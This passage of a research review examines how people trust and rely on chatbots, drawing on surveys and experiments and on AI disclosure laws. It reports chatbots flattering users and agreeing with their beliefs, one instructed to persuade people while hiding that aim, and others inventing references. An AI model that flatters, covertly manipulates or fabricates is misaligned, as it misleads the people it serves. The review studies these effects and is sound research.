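Use alone is weak evidence of trust, because people can use a chatbot and check everything it tells them. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey that asked 1,500 consumers in the US and UK about checking chatbots' answers. F-Secure sells security software to consumers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots are risky. The survey also asked non-users whether a security guarantee would change their minds.

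Of the chatbot users, 89.5% accepted responsibility for checking answers, but only 29.9% said they checked regularly. Another 34.6% checked sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. About 60% of users must therefore have accepted responsibility without checking regularly.

F-Secure describes some of these results inconsistently enough to change what the figures mean. In one place it says the 89.5% accept "full or partial responsibility", and in another that they think checking is fully or mostly up to them. It sometimes describes the 35.5% as people who rarely or never check answers, and sometimes as people who rarely or never check answers that sound confident.

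People who check only some answers are not necessarily careless, because some answers don't need checking. F-Secure argues that people check no more carefully when the subject is sensitive, but its figures are not broken down by task, such as asking about recipes or medicines.

The most common reasons for not checking were having no reliable source to check against (37.5%) and finding the answer already good enough (34.4%). Only 19.2% said checking took too long. In a separate question, 47.3% said they don't question a response further if it sounds right. An answer may sound right because it is well written or because it matches what the user already believes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

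F-Secure also compared "broad" users, who use chatbots for many kinds of tasks, with "scoped" users, who keep to certain tasks or to simple, low-stakes ones:

| How often they check | Broad users | Scoped users |
|---|---|---|
| Regularly | 24.7% | 36.8% |
| Sometimes | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Rarely or never | 41.4% | 25.8% |

People who keep to simple tasks checked the answers more, which one might not expect if checking depended only on the stakes. They may be warier of chatbots in general, and so both limit their use and check the answers more closely. If so, people's attitudes and behaviour agree better than the headline figures suggest. F-Secure's two other explanations are that using a chatbot for many tasks may create a general sense that it is fine, or that people who never checked much may have felt comfortable using it for more things. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

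Distrust also keeps some people from using chatbots at all. Of the 280 non-users, 42.9% said they did not trust chatbots, although almost as many (42.5%) saw no need for them. Surveys that include only users miss these people, so they may underestimate how much trust affects behaviour.

Checking is also self-reported here, so people who believe they ought to check may exaggerate how often they do. When respondents checked, 76.8% searched online, but about one in five asked the same chatbot again, which is a weak check because the chatbot may repeat its mistake.

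Logs of real conversations don't rely on self-reports, but they record only the checking users do within the chat. They miss online searches, the most common way of checking in F-Secure's survey. In Biswas and Lin's logs, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the cases where there was something to check. This is close to F-Secure's 29.9%, but that figure is a share of people, not replies. The 28.7% could mean that every user questioned about three in ten replies, or that a small group questioned nearly all of theirs and the rest questioned none.

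### Do people follow the advice?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a trial of what people do after a chatbot gives them personal advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited 2,302 people from a representative UK sample. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers told participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution.

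Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the figure slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Of those who had described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice, and the figure was above 60% for advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes.

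Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people did not adjust their reliance to the stakes. This is surprising under Mayer and colleagues' model, in which people with a given level of trust should be less willing to act on it as the risk rises. But it does not show that people followed advice they should have rejected. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed these before participants saw them. The advice was mostly sound, and following good advice about a serious problem is not over-reliance. The researchers also did not assign people to high or low stakes, so people with serious problems may have differed in other ways, such as being more determined to change something.

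It is also unclear how much the chatbot changed what people did. Someone who already planned to update their CV could truthfully say that they had followed advice to do so. The control group received advice about hobbies, so it does not show what people would have done about their careers without a chatbot, or after talking to a friend. Participants may also have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

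The trial is weaker evidence on whether participants followed the advice because they trusted it. They rated the advice on qualities such as how concrete, safe and valuable it was. These ratings did not predict whether they followed it, but their stated intention to follow it did. This fits the model that Lee and See borrowed from psychology, in which attitudes affect behaviour through intentions. An intention to follow one piece of advice is much more closely tied to the action than a general opinion of chatbots is.

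Other evidence suggests that people do not accept advice blindly. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad. Those participants had a visible reason to doubt the advice, which users may lack when a chatbot argues plausibly for a mistaken recommendation.

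Lit and colleagues compare trust and behaviour more directly. In their security experiment, the chatbot's advice turned bad for the last two tasks. After each task, participants rated how trustworthy its instructions were, and the ratings fell when the advice turned bad. The researchers classed participants as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 cases when it was good and in 11 of 28 when it was bad. But participants used the bad advice to complete 16 of their 30 tasks with the bad chatbot, more than the 11 cases in which they were classed as trusting it.

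Five participants gave the chatbot low ratings and did not follow its advice, while four gave it very low ratings but followed it. One of these four opened two firewall ports on the chatbot's advice, then wrote that they would not trust a chatbot to help the average person secure a computer. Another had little confidence in the firewall instructions but, having no experience with firewalls, followed them.

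The classification may even understate the mismatch, because the researchers decided whether a middle rating of 3 meant trust or distrust partly by looking at what the participant had done. This builds some agreement between trust and behaviour into the results. The study also had only 15 participants, and the researchers lost the computer logs of three of them, so they relied on questionnaires and feedback for those three. The study shows that people sometimes follow advice they distrust, but not how common this is.

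### How closely are trust and reliance related?

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) found that the correlation between trust and reliance is low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. The review covers automation in general, not just chatbots, and uses "dependence" for what most researchers call reliance.

They also reviewed experiments in which researchers changed how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A designer who looked only at trust ratings would therefore be right that dependence had increased but would overestimate by how much.

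Reported trust and behaviour may also diverge when a system gets worse. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a qualitative review, finds that a fall in reported trust does not consistently lead to a matching change in reliance. However, few of the studies it covers measured what people did after performance declined, so there is less evidence for this finding than the amount of research on trust might suggest.

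Trust can affect how much each person relies on a chatbot even when the correlation between trust and reliance across people is low. Suppose one user rates a good chatbot 6 out of 7 and a bad one 4, and follows their advice 50% and 30% of the time. Another user, who generally gives lower ratings, rates them 4 and 2 but follows their advice 70% and 50% of the time. Both users rely more on the chatbot they trust more, but for each chatbot, the user who reports more trust follows less of its advice.

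Some studies find a moderate correlation between reported trust and behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, trust correlated with following the AI's advice at 0.425. But the experiment had three groups, which saw different explanations or none, and the reported correlation within each group was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35).

An overall correlation can be positive when the correlation within every group is negative, but only if the groups differ greatly. If group membership explained equal shares of the variation in trust and in following advice, each share would have to be more than half. That would be an unusually large effect for a change in explanations, so one set of figures may be wrong or may measure something else. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the overall correlation of 0.425 is weak evidence that trust leads people to follow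 advice.

The name of the scale is also uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same coefficients but calls the ratings "subjective reliance" instead of trust. If the scale partly measures whether people say they rely on the AI, some of its correlation with following the AI's advice is unsurprising.

For chatbots, much of the evidence relates trust to frequency of use. In Bouyzourn and Birch's study of students, those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for less frequent users. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how familiar students were with language models and how well they thought they understood them. Students who thought they understood how the models work reported less trust.

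Bouyzourn and Birch conclude that frequent use increases trust, but a single survey cannot establish this. Students who trusted ChatGPT from the start may have used it more, and those who found mistakes may have lost trust and stopped using it. One student they interviewed came to trust it more because its answers kept proving "accurate or close enough", which supports their interpretation in at least one case.

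### Why do trust and behaviour diverge?

Trust ratings and behaviour often concern different things. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broader impression of a system, and reliance as accepting or rejecting its advice case by case. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no link between people's general propensity to trust and how much they relied on AI. It instead proposes measuring trust after each problem and comparing it with the next decision, so that the trust measured is more specific to the behaviour.

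Lit and colleagues show that even a rating given right after a task can be a poor measure of whether someone trusts the chatbot's advice. One participant refused its advice to disable the screen lock but raised their trust rating from 2 to 3, apparently because its directions to the settings menu were accurate. Another knew its antivirus advice was wrong and ignored it, but still raised their rating from 1 on the previous task to 3. Both participants judged the advice well, but their ratings also reflected other things the chatbot had done.

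Convenience can also make it sensible to use a chatbot one does not trust. Suppose a chatbot's draft is usable 60% of the time, a usable draft saves 20 minutes, and checking each draft takes 5 minutes. A user who discards bad drafts and does the work themselves saves 7 minutes per draft on average (0.6 × 20 − 5). They have good reason to use the chatbot every day and to say that they do not trust it. But this only explains heavy use by people who check the drafts. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

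Many people who do not check an AI's answers may lack a way to do so, rather than the time. The participant who followed doubtful firewall instructions had no relevant knowledge and no internet access. F-Secure's respondents could search the web, but they cited the lack of a reliable source about twice as often as the time it takes to check. Telling such users to be more careful would do little unless they had something to check the answers against.

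There is less evidence for habit. In F-Secure's survey, 44.1% of people who used chatbots weekly accepted plausible-sounding answers without further questions, compared with 58.1% of those who used chatbots several times a day. Habit could explain this difference, but people may also have had good experiences with chatbots, or less critical people may use them more. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record how often the chatbot was right.

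Measurement error also weakens correlations. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust measure × reliability of the behaviour measure)

where reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. If the true correlation is 0.6, the trust scale has a reliability of 0.9 and the behaviour measure has one of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.4. A behaviour measure can easily be that noisy if it comes from only a few decisions. Better trust questionnaires would therefore not help much here, since even a perfect one would raise the observed correlation only to 0.42. Observing more decisions from each person would help more.

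Random error does not explain why someone writes that they have little confidence in a set of instructions and then follows them, though it might hide a link between trust and reliance in a large sample.

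## What makes people trust a chatbot?

Gulati and Oliver trace trust in chatbots to four features of the conversation: fluent language, apparent social presence, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use. They conclude that design features "manufacture" this trust and that chatbots do not earn it by being reliable. They rely on other people's experiments. Most of these measure how much people say they trust a chatbot, which may not match how they act, and most used GPT-4o or older models, which were less accurate than today's best.

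### Length and a confident tone

Chatbot answers differ much more in length and in how sure they sound than in fluency, because almost every chatbot now writes fluent prose. Fluency alone therefore can't explain why a user believes one answer and doubts another.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 301 people in the US. Each participant saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. These estimates are a measure of stated trust, but researchers can compare them directly with the model's accuracy.

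In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the chance that a random correct answer got a higher estimate than a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and people scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which users never see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

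People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models got only 50% to 55% right, so anyone used to seeing them do better would have guessed too high.

In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", whatever their internal probabilities were. They also varied the length of the answers. The shortest were a single sentence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115, depending on the model.

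People were more confident in an answer when it sounded surer, and also when it was longer. The comparison of long explanations with short ones gave a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the data were 25 times more likely if length made a difference than if it did not. This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The extra text did not help people spot errors. Their score for telling right from wrong was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the data favoured no real difference. The models gave reasons for their wrong answers too, though it is reasonable to find an answer more convincing when it comes with reasons.

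The exam questions also gave a behavioural measure, because participants chose their own answer after seeing the model's. Their answer matched the model's in 82% of cases, though some participants would have picked the same option anyway. Relying on the model was also sensible, because most participants would probably have done worse alone. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which people without specialist knowledge got 35% of similar questions right.

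Fluency can also lose its appeal. One student whom Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed liked ChatGPT's writing at first, but later noticed that it repeated the same sentence structures. She said that it "sounds great if you skim it" but has little substance.

### Human-like design and warmth

Companies often give chatbots human traits, hoping that people will accept them more readily. In *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, a meta-analysis of research on text-based chatbots, Klein (2025) began by noting that it was still unclear whether this works in general, and under what circumstances.

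What makes people trust a chatbot seems to depend partly on their country. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran two experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries chatted freely with a chatbot. Making it more human-like increased anthropomorphism in every country, but it did not increase trust or engagement everywhere. A design that raised them in one country could lower them in another, so the average effect across countries could be close to zero even if the effect in each was strong. The researchers conclude that human-like design is not risky in itself. Three of the four work at Google, which makes chatbots, although the result would not suit a company hoping that human-like design increases trust everywhere.

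A warm tone had no significant overall effect on either of two kinds of trust in an AI, according to an American experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The 804 participants imagined being one of the parties to a dispute and read an AI's reply about it. Some read a neutral version, and others read the same content in the tone of a close friend. All of them then rated their performance trust (whether the AI was capable and dependable, for example) and their moral trust (whether it was truthful and had integrity).

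In a second experiment, with 801 people, the researchers attributed the same neutral replies either to an AI or to a person. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants rated moral trust about 1.1 points higher and performance trust about 0.6 points higher when the replies were attributed to a person. People's stated trust therefore depended much more on who they thought was replying than on how friendly the reply sounded.

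Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that a chatbot's warmth had a small, indirect effect on trust. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either praised them or kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants who were praised reported more social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone (4.10 versus 3.56 on a 7-point scale), and people who felt more social presence reported more trust. Through this route, praise raised trust in the chatbot's competence by an estimated 0.16 points and emotional trust by 0.27.

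The second link is less certain than the first, because the researchers controlled the chatbot's tone but not how much social presence people felt. The emotional trust scale also partly measures attachment, since one item is about feeling "personal loss" if the chatbot were no longer available. But the experiment may have underestimated the effect of warmth, because participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the praising chatbot at 4.97 for warmth and compliments and the neutral one at 4.81.

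Some people react badly when a chatbot seems human. Another of Bouyzourn and Birch's interviewees found ChatGPT's human-like communication "absolutely terrifying", and the student who had tired of its prose said that any attempt to seem human made her distrust it. Gulati and Oliver suspect that a face could reduce trust. They think plain text makes people feel anonymous and unjudged, which may be why many companies have not added avatars. If they are right, more social presence does not always mean more trust, even on their account.

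### Flattery and agreement

A chatbot can be sycophantic in what it says as well as in its tone. Cheng and colleagues had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified. This group reported 8% more performance trust and 9% more moral trust than the other group, a little under half a point on each scale, and was more inclined to use the model again. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

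However, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers told the comparison group's chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from users marking down the harsh chatbot rather than favouring the flattering one. The researchers left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval.

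These results concern stated trust and intentions, but Cheng and colleagues also looked at what people wrote. In letters to the other party in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. This shows that the replies influenced people, but it doesn't show that trust was the reason.

By contrast, *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found that sycophancy reduced trust when questions had correct answers. In the study, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version built to agree with whatever they believed. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 people using ordinary ChatGPT, 47 consulted it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50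 using the sycophantic version.

This behavioural measure probably overstates how much people relied on the sycophantic version. When a chatbot endorses someone's guess, that person gives the same answer whether they follow the chatbot or ignore it. Of the 16 people who followed the sycophantic version throughout without ever seeing the correct answers, 15 said that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. Most of them blamed its tendency to agree with them.

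Carro acknowledges that the sycophancy was highly exaggerated. The study also excluded 70 people who had not followed instructions or whose sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. The type of question probably matters too. People who ask a chatbot to check a date want it to correct them, and can easily see when it is only repeating their guess. They cannot check its answer this way when they describe a quarrel with a friend, and its agreement may look like good judgement. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic model as for the critical one.

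Agreement may also gain more trust without compliments. Sun and Wang's chatbot either adapted its opinion of self-driving cars to the user's or kept presenting both sides. Adapting made it seem more authentic when its tone was neutral (4.09 against 3.71 out of 7) but less authentic when it praised the user (3.55 against 4.03). The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in perceived authenticity. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that sycophancy raised moral trust less when the reply was also warm. If this pattern is real, sycophancy is most likely to gain trust when it takes the form of a sober reply that happens to agree with the user, which is also the form users are least likely to notice.

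### Consistency and ease of use

Much of the evidence on Gulati and Oliver's other two drivers comes from surveys and interviews. Bouyzourn and Birch asked their 115 students to rate ChatGPT on seven qualities, and compared the ratings with how much the students said they trusted it overall. The table shows each quality's simple correlation with trust, then how much higher trust was for each extra point on that quality when the other six ratings were equal.

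| Quality | Correlation with trust | Coefficient with the other six equal |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Transparency | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Ease of use | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Low ethical risk | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Predictability | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Reputation | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Human-likeness | 0.14 | −0.01 |

In the second column of figures, only expertise and ethical risk were statistically significant. Students who found ChatGPT easy to use trusted it more, but they also tended to think it was knowledgeable and low in risk, and ease of use explained little more of their trust beyond that. Ease of use may still affect trust independently, since 115 people are too few to separate seven related qualities reliably. The direction of cause is also unclear. Frequent and infrequent users differed most on ease of use, and people may find a tool easy because they use it a lot.

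Gulati and Oliver count a tool's practical value as part of ease of use. One of the computer science students trusted ChatGPT with debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug", and he could see which within minutes. His trust was based on performance, and it is hard to see why it should count as a product of design.

Consistency is also difficult to classify. The same student said that he could trust ChatGPT more if its answers were more consistent, and another lost confidence because it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Both treated consistency as a sign of reliability. It is an imperfect sign, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time, but an unreliable chatbot will often contradict itself.

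A chatbot that keeps to a consistent position can irritate people. Sun and Wang's experiment measured psychological reactance, the annoyance and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. Participants showed more of it towards the chatbot that kept giving both sides than towards the one that adapted to them (2.75 against 2.09). The researchers estimate that, by reducing reactance, adapting raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.25 points. They also report such an effect on emotional trust, but their figures do not support it, since the estimate was −0.01 and its margin of error included zero.

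One of the Shanghai pupils Qiu and colleagues interviewed said her trust came from feeling that something would always respond when she needed help. An interview like this cannot separate the appeal of a prompt reply from the appeal of a useful one.

In the table, two of the qualities most closely related to trust, transparency and low ethical risk, resemble items on the official lists of what makes AI trustworthy. This is hard to square with Gulati and Oliver's argument that trust depends less on such qualities than on surface cues. But the students were rating how transparent ChatGPT seemed, and a clear, confident explanation could make a system seem transparent without revealing anything about how it works.

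### Accuracy, errors and recovery

Mistakes that people can see have a large effect on trust. In McGrath and colleagues' study, stated trust in a virtual assistant was 1.65 points lower on a 7-point scale after a bad recommendation than after a good one. Sycophancy changed trust by less than half a point in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. The comparison is rough because the scales and designs differ, but it suggests that a chatbot's manner affects trust less than its performance does when people know how well it has performed.

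People often do not know whether a chatbot's answers are correct. Carro tested the effect of this by showing half of the participants the correct answer after each question. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, stated trust fell significantly in the half who saw the answers but not in the other half. With about 25 people in each half, this does not establish a real difference between them. Among users of ordinary ChatGPT, stated trust rose in both halves, even though nobody confirmed to one half that the chatbot was right. Some people in that half may have recognised correct answers themselves.

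Trust can be slow to return after an error. Carro cites an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) in which trust fell severely and recovered very slowly after a system gave wrong answers with misplaced confidence. A confident tone may therefore raise trust only until users discover a mistake, and then make the loss of trust worse. Speaking as a friend may reduce that loss, as it did in Mou, Ye and Ma's investment game.

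People can also keep trusting language models after a bad experience by blaming something else for it. Most people who had used Carro's sycophantic chatbot still planned to use language models. Of the whole group, 38% said they would do so under other conditions, such as with ordinary ChatGPT, and 20% mentioned very good past experiences. They seem to have blamed the failure on one version.

Qiu and colleagues found similar tolerance among the pupils. Of the 15 they interviewed, 14 had received unsatisfactory answers, including invented information. One said chatbots had made up references for her essays, yet she still described AI as "rational, stable, and trustworthy". This could be over-trust, or it could be reasonable if she now checks the references and uses the chatbot for things it does well.

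People also reject advice for reasons other than visible errors, and some of the advice they reject is good. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study overrode the model in 18% of cases. They were right on 33% of those questions, while the model was right on 39%. This is under-reliance, measured by behaviour, but it lowered their overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. People in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews were far more reluctant to take advice, and turned down most of the advice that would have corrected them.

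People may also trust a chatbot less for telling them something they do not want to hear, even when it is right. For the imagined disputes in their first two experiments, Cheng and colleagues chose real posts from an online forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants said they trusted replies that agreed with this judgement less than replies that took the writer's side. If the forum's users were right, the less trusted replies gave the better advice.

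### Differences between users

Qiu and colleagues used questionnaires from 152 pupils in Shanghai, with an average age of about 16, to test whether teenagers' psychology explains how much they trust chatbots. Stated trust correlated significantly with psychological resilience (the ability to recover from setbacks), but not with self-rated AI literacy, sense of identity or social anxiety. The correlation with resilience was 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in trust, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four traits at once.

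Boys reported more trust than girls, averaging 39.1 and 34.5 respectively on a scale from 12 to 60. This gap is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, much larger than the effect of any of the traits. Age alone did not predict trust, though the pupils were too close in age for this to mean much. Among those older than about 16 and a half, more socially anxious pupils trusted chatbots less, but younger pupils showed no such link. The researchers looked for effects of age and gender only after finding weak correlations with the traits, so other studies need to confirm these results.

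The pupils' answers also reflect what they use chatbots for. Most used them for schoolwork, often with their teachers' and parents' encouragement, and saw them as tools. One said that if she was unsure of an answer and the chatbot gave a different one, she would "definitely believe it". Another complained that chatbots were too compliant to be of lasting emotional value. The interviews suggested that many pupils overestimated their AI literacy, which may be why the questionnaire found no link between literacy and trust. Bouyzourn and Birch found a negative link, but they too relied on students' own assessments of their literacy.

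Among the Edinburgh students, trust in ChatGPT differed significantly with their general outlook on AI. Those who expected AI to have a mainly positive effect on society rated their trust at 3.55 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.02 for those who expected both good and bad effects. Field of study and type of degree made no significant difference.

Some people are more inclined than others to treat a chatbot as a social partner. Fabes and colleagues cite research linking loneliness to greater anthropomorphism, emotional connection and trust. They also describe a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more emotionally dependent on it.

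Cheng and colleagues found little sign that only certain people are susceptible to flattery. Gender, agreeableness and prior use of AI were related to how people rated the chatbot, but none of the measured traits, including age and personality, significantly changed how much sycophancy raised stated trust. In one experiment, however, sycophantic replies did more to convince people that they were in the right if they already had a positive attitude to AI.

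### Manufactured or earned?

One of the two claims in Gulati and Oliver's conclusion is that design can raise trust without making a chatbot more reliable. Experiments on length, confident wording and agreement support this well for stated trust. Experiments on human-like design support it only in some places, and a friendly tone has little effect by itself.

Contrary to the other claim, people's trust does depend partly on reliability. Perceived expertise was the best predictor of trust among the Edinburgh students, and news of a bad recommendation lowers trust sharply. People try to judge whether a chatbot knows what it is talking about, but for many questions they have little to go on except how the answer sounds. Design should therefore matter most where people rarely learn whether the advice was right, as with a quarrel or a career decision, and least where they find out at once, as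 with a bug in a program.

"Manufactured" also suggests intent. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers train models to satisfy users in the short term. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, this training can produce sycophancy that no designer asked for. Whether the effect was intended makes little difference to the user, but it matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because removing a deliberate feature is easier than changing what people reward.

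There is much less behavioural evidence, and it is mixed. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people mostly followed the models when it was in their interest to do so, while many of Carro's participants abandoned a chatbot that flattered them. A better test would vary a chatbot's manner and accuracy independently over several weeks of ordinary use, let only some users find out how its advice turned out, and record which advice users followed and which they checked. If users stayed with a confident but inaccurate chatbot even when they could see its mistakes, Gulati and Oliver's stronger claim would be right.

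## Do AI notices and certification labels help people judge how far to trust?

Notices and labels could give users a basis for trust other than how a chatbot's answers sound. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to give an AI notice, partly to help users calibrate their trust.

### What the EU notice has to contain

Providers must tell users explicitly that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's guidelines let providers choose how to do this. For example, a chatbot can introduce itself as AI in its first message, the screen can show a banner, or a voice assistant can announce it at the start of a call. Users must have the information by the start of their first interaction, and it must be easy to notice and understand. A line in the terms and conditions does not count, nor does calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating generally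 that "Services on this website use AI".

The notice does not have to mention error rates or what the company hopes to gain from the conversation. In addition to the notice, the guidelines require AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating, to disclose whom they are acting for.

The European Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. It wants to avoid disrupting conversations and causing "banner blindness", in which people see a message so often that they stop noticing it. But it thinks reminders will probably be needed in riskier situations, such as conversations with children or elderly people, advice on health, law or money, and chats in which users are distressed or may become attached to the chatbot. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused.

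These rules are easiest to apply to a chatbot with a single purpose. Someone using a general chatbot may switch from recipes to pensions within a minute, so its provider has to either remind every user or detect when the subject becomes risky.

Providers can leave out the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard from EU consumer law. The provider works out who is likely to use the system, then asks how much an average member of that audience would notice. A coding assistant available only to professional developers needs no notice, but a helpdesk chatbot does, because customers may think a person is writing the replies.

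The European Commission wants the exception to cover only cases that leave almost no doubt. It does not accept that people recognise a chatbot just because they know chatbots exist, and it rules out the exception where a system's users include children or others who may find it less obvious that the system is an AI. A general chatbot therefore normally has to give notice even to people who opened it to talk to an AI.

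Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face lower limits. National authorities handle most enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it.

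### Companion chatbots in California and China

California has had a notice rule for companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines such chatbots as systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

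California's law requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. In the EU, providers must give notice unless the use of AI is obvious. A chatbot that left people unsure might therefore need a notice in the EU but not in California.

California's rules are stricter when an operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then always disclose that the chatbot is AI. During long conversations, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Adam's Law (SB 1119), signed on 10 September 2026, will replace these rules for minors. It takes effect in January 2027, and most of its new duties start on 1 July that year. Operators will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Many of these protections concern the chatbot's design. For example,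 operators that admit children must assess the risks before release and switch off the chatbot's long-term memory by default.

China's rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily reported in *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The online journal Just Security explains that providers must tell users of all ages that they are talking to AI and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers also may not cater to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent.

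| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that interacts directly with people | Companion chatbots | Human-like services for continuing emotional interaction |
| When users must be told | Always, unless it is obvious | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | Always |
| Reminders | In riskier situations | Every three hours for known minors | Break reminder after two hours |
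| Status in December 2026 | In force since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026; new rules for minors in 2027 | In force since 15 July 2026 |

The timed reminders in California and China mainly address dependence, not the quality of the chatbot's advice.

### An AI label against a disclosure of intent

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this kind of notice makes people harder to persuade. The experiment ran in the week before Article 50 began to apply, with 1,500 UK adults recruited online. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again.

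The chatbot, which ran on a recent OpenAI model, argued for the policy in every conversation. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. It behaved the same way for everyone, but participants saw different information on the survey page:

- The control group (509 people) saw no disclosure.
- The label group (494) saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat, and a banner throughout it.
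- The intent group (497) saw the same label, plus the chatbot's instructions: the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the label group and 6.3 in the intent group. The label made no meaningful difference. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and their statistical test ruled out a larger one. The label also had practically no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

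Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the control group, which saw no label, 98% to 99% said they had talked to one. In the control group, 29.5% even remembered seeing a label.

The result fits two earlier findings that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues found that conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human.

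The experiment favoured notices in one respect, because it used a card and a permanent banner, which is more than most providers will have to show. But we cannot judge from it how well a notice protects people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, for example on a helpdesk or over the phone. Article 50 is also meant to prevent that kind of deception.

The intent disclosure cut persuasion by about half. Participants who saw it argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly angrier. They also thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported heavier penalties for it. The effect did not measurably depend on whether participants had supported the policy beforehand.

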